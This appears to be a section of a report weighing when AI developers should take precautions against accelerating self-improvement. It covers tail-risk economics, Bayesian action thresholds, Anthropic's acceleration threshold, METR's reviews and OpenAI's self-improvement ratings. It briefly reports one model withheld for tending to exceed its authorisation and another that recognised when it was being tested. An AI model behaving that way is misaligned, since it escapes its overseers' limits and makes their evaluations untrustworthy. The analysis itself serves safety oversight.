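Martin Weitzman took this reasoning to its extreme in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Let y be the logarithm of the ratio of future consumption to today's, and let η measure aversion to risk. In a standard economic model, an extra unit of future consumption is worth e^(−ηy) times as much as one today, before any discounting for time. If η = 2 and consumption falls by 99%, that extra unit is worth 10,000 times as much. How much society should give up now to have a little more later depends on the average of e^(−ηy) over all possible futures.

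If y is normal with a known mean μ and standard deviation s, the average of e^(−ηy) is finite and equals e^(−ημ + η²s²/2). But if society must estimate s from limited data, y follows a Student t distribution. As y falls towards collapse, e^(−ηy) then grows exponentially while the probability shrinks only as a power of y, so the average is infinite. Under this result, which Weitzman called the dismal theorem, society should be willing to give up almost anything for a little protection against collapse, however unlikely collapse is.

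The theorem assumes that the spread could be arbitrarily large, and that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman showed that capping losses makes the answer finite, but that the answer grows without limit as the cap rises.

William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that these conditions are restrictive, though he accepted that the choice of distribution matters a great deal. He objected mainly to the assumption about consumption near zero, because it implies that people would pay almost any price to remove a tiny chance of ruin, and they don't behave that way.

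A safety team can accept Weitzman's point about tails without concluding that the expected loss is infinite. Uncertainty about the spread raised the risk from 1% to 4%, which is a large increase, but no probability can exceed 100%. The expected loss is therefore finite unless the team treats the possible loss itself as infinite, and the team can still compare it with the cost of precautions.

### How sure is sure enough?

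Suppose a precaution costs C if there has been no break, and skipping it costs L if there has been one, after subtracting what the precaution would have cost. If a break has probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C from false alarms, and not acting has an expected cost of pL from missed breaks. Acting is better when:

p > C / (C + L)

If missing a break would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the team should act once a break is more than 10% likely. If it would do 99 times as much harm, the threshold is 1%. The threshold is higher for a precaution that would prevent only part of the damage, because taking it would avoid less harm.

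Different precautions have different thresholds, so a team can take some without taking all of them. The table uses invented costs in arbitrary units.

| Precaution | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed break | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test internal models every month | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Start a security programme now | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Stop training for six months | 60 | 90 | 40% |

In the earlier example with 12 results, the evidence for a break had a Bayes factor of 3, which raised the probability of a break from 5% to 14%. The evidence was not statistically significant once the forecaster allowed for the search over dates. Given these costs, however, a 14% probability is enough to justify testing monthly and improving security, but not stopping training.

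A significance test can't give this answer because it limits the rate of false alarms to a fixed figure, such as 5%, whatever a false alarm or a missed break would cost. The Bayes factor needed to justify a precaution is:

(C/L) × (1 − prior)/prior

If the prior probability of a break is 5% and missing one is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, a Bayes factor of 2.1 in favor of a break is enough to justify acting. If the two errors are equally harmful, the Bayes factor must be at least 19. A statistically significant result can therefore be too weak to act on. For example, if breaks are rare, a p-value of 0.04 is not enough to justify a costly and irreversible measure.

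Waiting is sensible when the next results will be informative and the precaution would still work afterwards. In the example with slopes of 15 and 29, six more months could turn even odds into odds of 33 to 1. A developer could reasonably wait that long before taking a measure that works within days, such as restricting access to a model, but not before starting a security programme that takes a year.

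### The case against acting early

An alarm that sounds at a probability of 10% will be false nine times out of ten, even if the forecaster's probabilities are accurate. If five such alarms are independent, all five will be false 59% of the time. People who hear five false alarms may well conclude that the forecaster is unreliable and ignore the sixth alarm.

Weather forecasting provides evidence of this. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by between 12% and 29%. Responding to a tornado warning means spending a few minutes in a shelter, which is a far smaller burden than a pause in training would be for a company.

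A forecaster can count lost credibility as part of the loss from a false alarm. If the security programme in the table came with a public warning, and a false warning added a loss of 20 units in trust, the threshold would rise from 10% to 25%. The 14% probability would then be too low to justify the programme. This is a good reason to begin quiet preparations early and keep public alarms for stronger evidence. Publishing the probability with the warning also helps, because people can then judge the forecaster on a series of warnings instead of on each one.

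Pauses also directly delay training and releases. OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 and briefly stopped training its most capable systems, resuming only after it had cut off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A successor came out nearly two months later. OpenAI withheld the model because it tended to exceed its authorisation, not because of a suspected break in a trend. The episode suggests that a large developer can survive a short pause, but not that it could survive pausing every time a trend appears to break.

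### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's set of safety commitments, includes a threshold that applies to a break in the trend of its own progress. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July. As Cotra summarises the policy, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects overall capabilities to be advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI's automation of research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

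According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development by the time it reaches the threshold. The threshold is therefore a deadline for safeguards, and if they take a year to build, Anthropic has to start a year before it expects to reach it.

The definition has changed several times. In 2025 it was based on effective training compute, which combines computing power with improvements in method. The threshold was an increase in one year equal to two years of growth at the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. Version 3 of the policy defined it as compressing two years of progress, at the pace from 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the growth of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic clarified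 the definition in version 3.1.

Replacing the 2018–2024 baseline avoids one kind of false alarm, because on Epoch's trend line with a change in slope, the public frontier's pace nearly doubled in 2024, before AI was doing much AI research. But the newer baseline is also harder to exceed, because it uses the fastest sustained rate instead of an average.

### Has Anthropic crossed it?

Anthropic said in its August risk report that its models had not reached the threshold. In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it reported a speedup of at least 1.5, according to thezvi. That is a lower bound, so it doesn't rule out a speedup of 2 or more. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Based on METR's assessment and the policy, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

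The disagreement is partly about what to measure:

| What has to double | Estimate | Above 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in capabilities | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Too close to tell |
| Growth in capabilities, counting only AI's contribution | About 1.7 | Probably not |
| Productivity of individual researchers | More than 2 | Probably yes |

The first row is closest to the current wording, which requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the doubling. The 1.7 figure is based on METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration, and the last row is based on Kwa's inference from merged code.

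On the first reading, whether Anthropic has reached the threshold depends on the burden of proof. If we treat METR's interval as a rough probability distribution, the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 is about 40%. Someone who requires proof of a crossing would conclude that Anthropic has not reached the threshold, while someone who requires proof that it is still safely below would conclude that it must act as if it had. The second standard is better for security work, where a missed break does far more harm than a false alarm, and 40% is well above the probability at which that standard calls for action.

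A different baseline could still change the answer, since Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. According to ETV Bharat, the analysis McCandlish promised in November is also meant to cover how the company stands relative to its policy.

Whether the threshold gives early warning depends on the words "observe or expect". An observed doubling gives late warning, because the faster progress has already happened. Suppose Anthropic judged by the gain over the past twelve months and the rate suddenly became k times the old one. If k is at least 2, the gain would reach two years' worth of old progress after 1/(k − 1) years, which is one year if the rate doubles and six months if it triples. If k is less than 2, such as 1.9, the gain would never reach that level. An expected doubling can give earlier warning, but only if the company makes forecasts and acts on them.

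### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reasoning

METR has twice reviewed what Anthropic's risk reports say about automated research. The first review was *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very low catastrophic risk from automating research in any field.

METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. A company that watches only for full automation, which is a late sign of danger, could miss an earlier doubling in the speed of research.

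Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. That kind of reassurance takes months to build up and is unavailable for models that a company uses only internally, such as the three unreleased ones behind much of METR's later estimate.

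METR asked Anthropic for more leading indicators of progress. One candidate is an index that Anthropic published in September, which rates how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that AI "leads" a task when it can complete most of it from a high-level instruction, under human oversight. The share of work that AI led rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

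This could give earlier warning than a capability trend, because a change in how a company works should come before the better models that result. But nobody knows how the share translates into speed. If tasks took equal time and followed one another, making 26% of them instantaneous would make research 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed this way alone would require a share of 50%. AI also helps with most of the remaining tasks, so the speedup could be larger. Anthropic would need to compare the index with actual progress for some time before setting a threshold on it.

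Other leading indicators have stopped working. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" but was less confident in it because its best task-based tests had become saturated.

METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true, since an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low. The danger is that people will see a crossing without harm as a false alarm and raise the threshold.

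According to Brinsa, METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from the private version and suggested that calling it roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two. When an estimate is this close to a threshold, reporting only which side it falls on leaves out the most important information, which is how close it is.

The public also learned of the possible crossing late. Anthropic published its report a month after 15 July, and METR's review followed on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. At 26 points a year, Anthropic's models would have gained about 8 points in those 113 days, more than the jump that made Claude Mythos Preview stand out in April. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training at least two more models. The August report covered February to July, so if Anthropic keeps that schedule, a change just after the cut-off could go unreported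 for six months or more unless a system card mentions it.

### OpenAI's self-improvement category

OpenAI rates the danger from each model in several categories, including AI self-improvement. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* defined two levels for self-improvement. A model is High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research.

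According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released with a High rating for self-improvement. The card rates GPT-6.2 Sol below that level.

OpenAI assesses this level by testing what a model can do, so it can assign the rating before the company's pace measurably changes. In one test, models rewrote the code for training a small language model. *2027*, by therandomarchivist, reports that Astra cut the training time by 42.87% on average and Sol by 14.59%, which makes training 1.75 and 1.17 times as fast, respectively. These were short experiments on a single type of chip, so they are weak evidence of how much either model speeds up a large research programme. Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, which makes any rating based on tests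 less certain.

The public rating came with the model's release, after OpenAI had been using the model internally. Any help with research begins with internal use, so a rating published at release is late by at least the length of that use. Astra is also described as the first *released* model to reach High, so an unreleased model could have reached it earlier.

The 2025 framework gives a leading and a lagging indicator for the Critical level. The leading indicator is an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

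In a feedback loop, the lagging indicator could come very late. The loop in the earlier table starts at 25.8 points a year in October 2026 and doubles its rate with every 25.8 points gained. Progress would reach five times the old rate of 13.6 points a year after about 11 months. If OpenAI then waited three months to confirm that the pace had lasted, progress would be more than nine times as fast as the old rate. These dates are only illustrative, but a rule that requires several months of sustained acceleration gives the least warning when progress is accelerating fastest, so the leading indicator would have to provide that warning. The GPT-6.2 card has a section on tests for High self-improvement but none for Critical self-improvement, although it has one for Critical biological capabilities.
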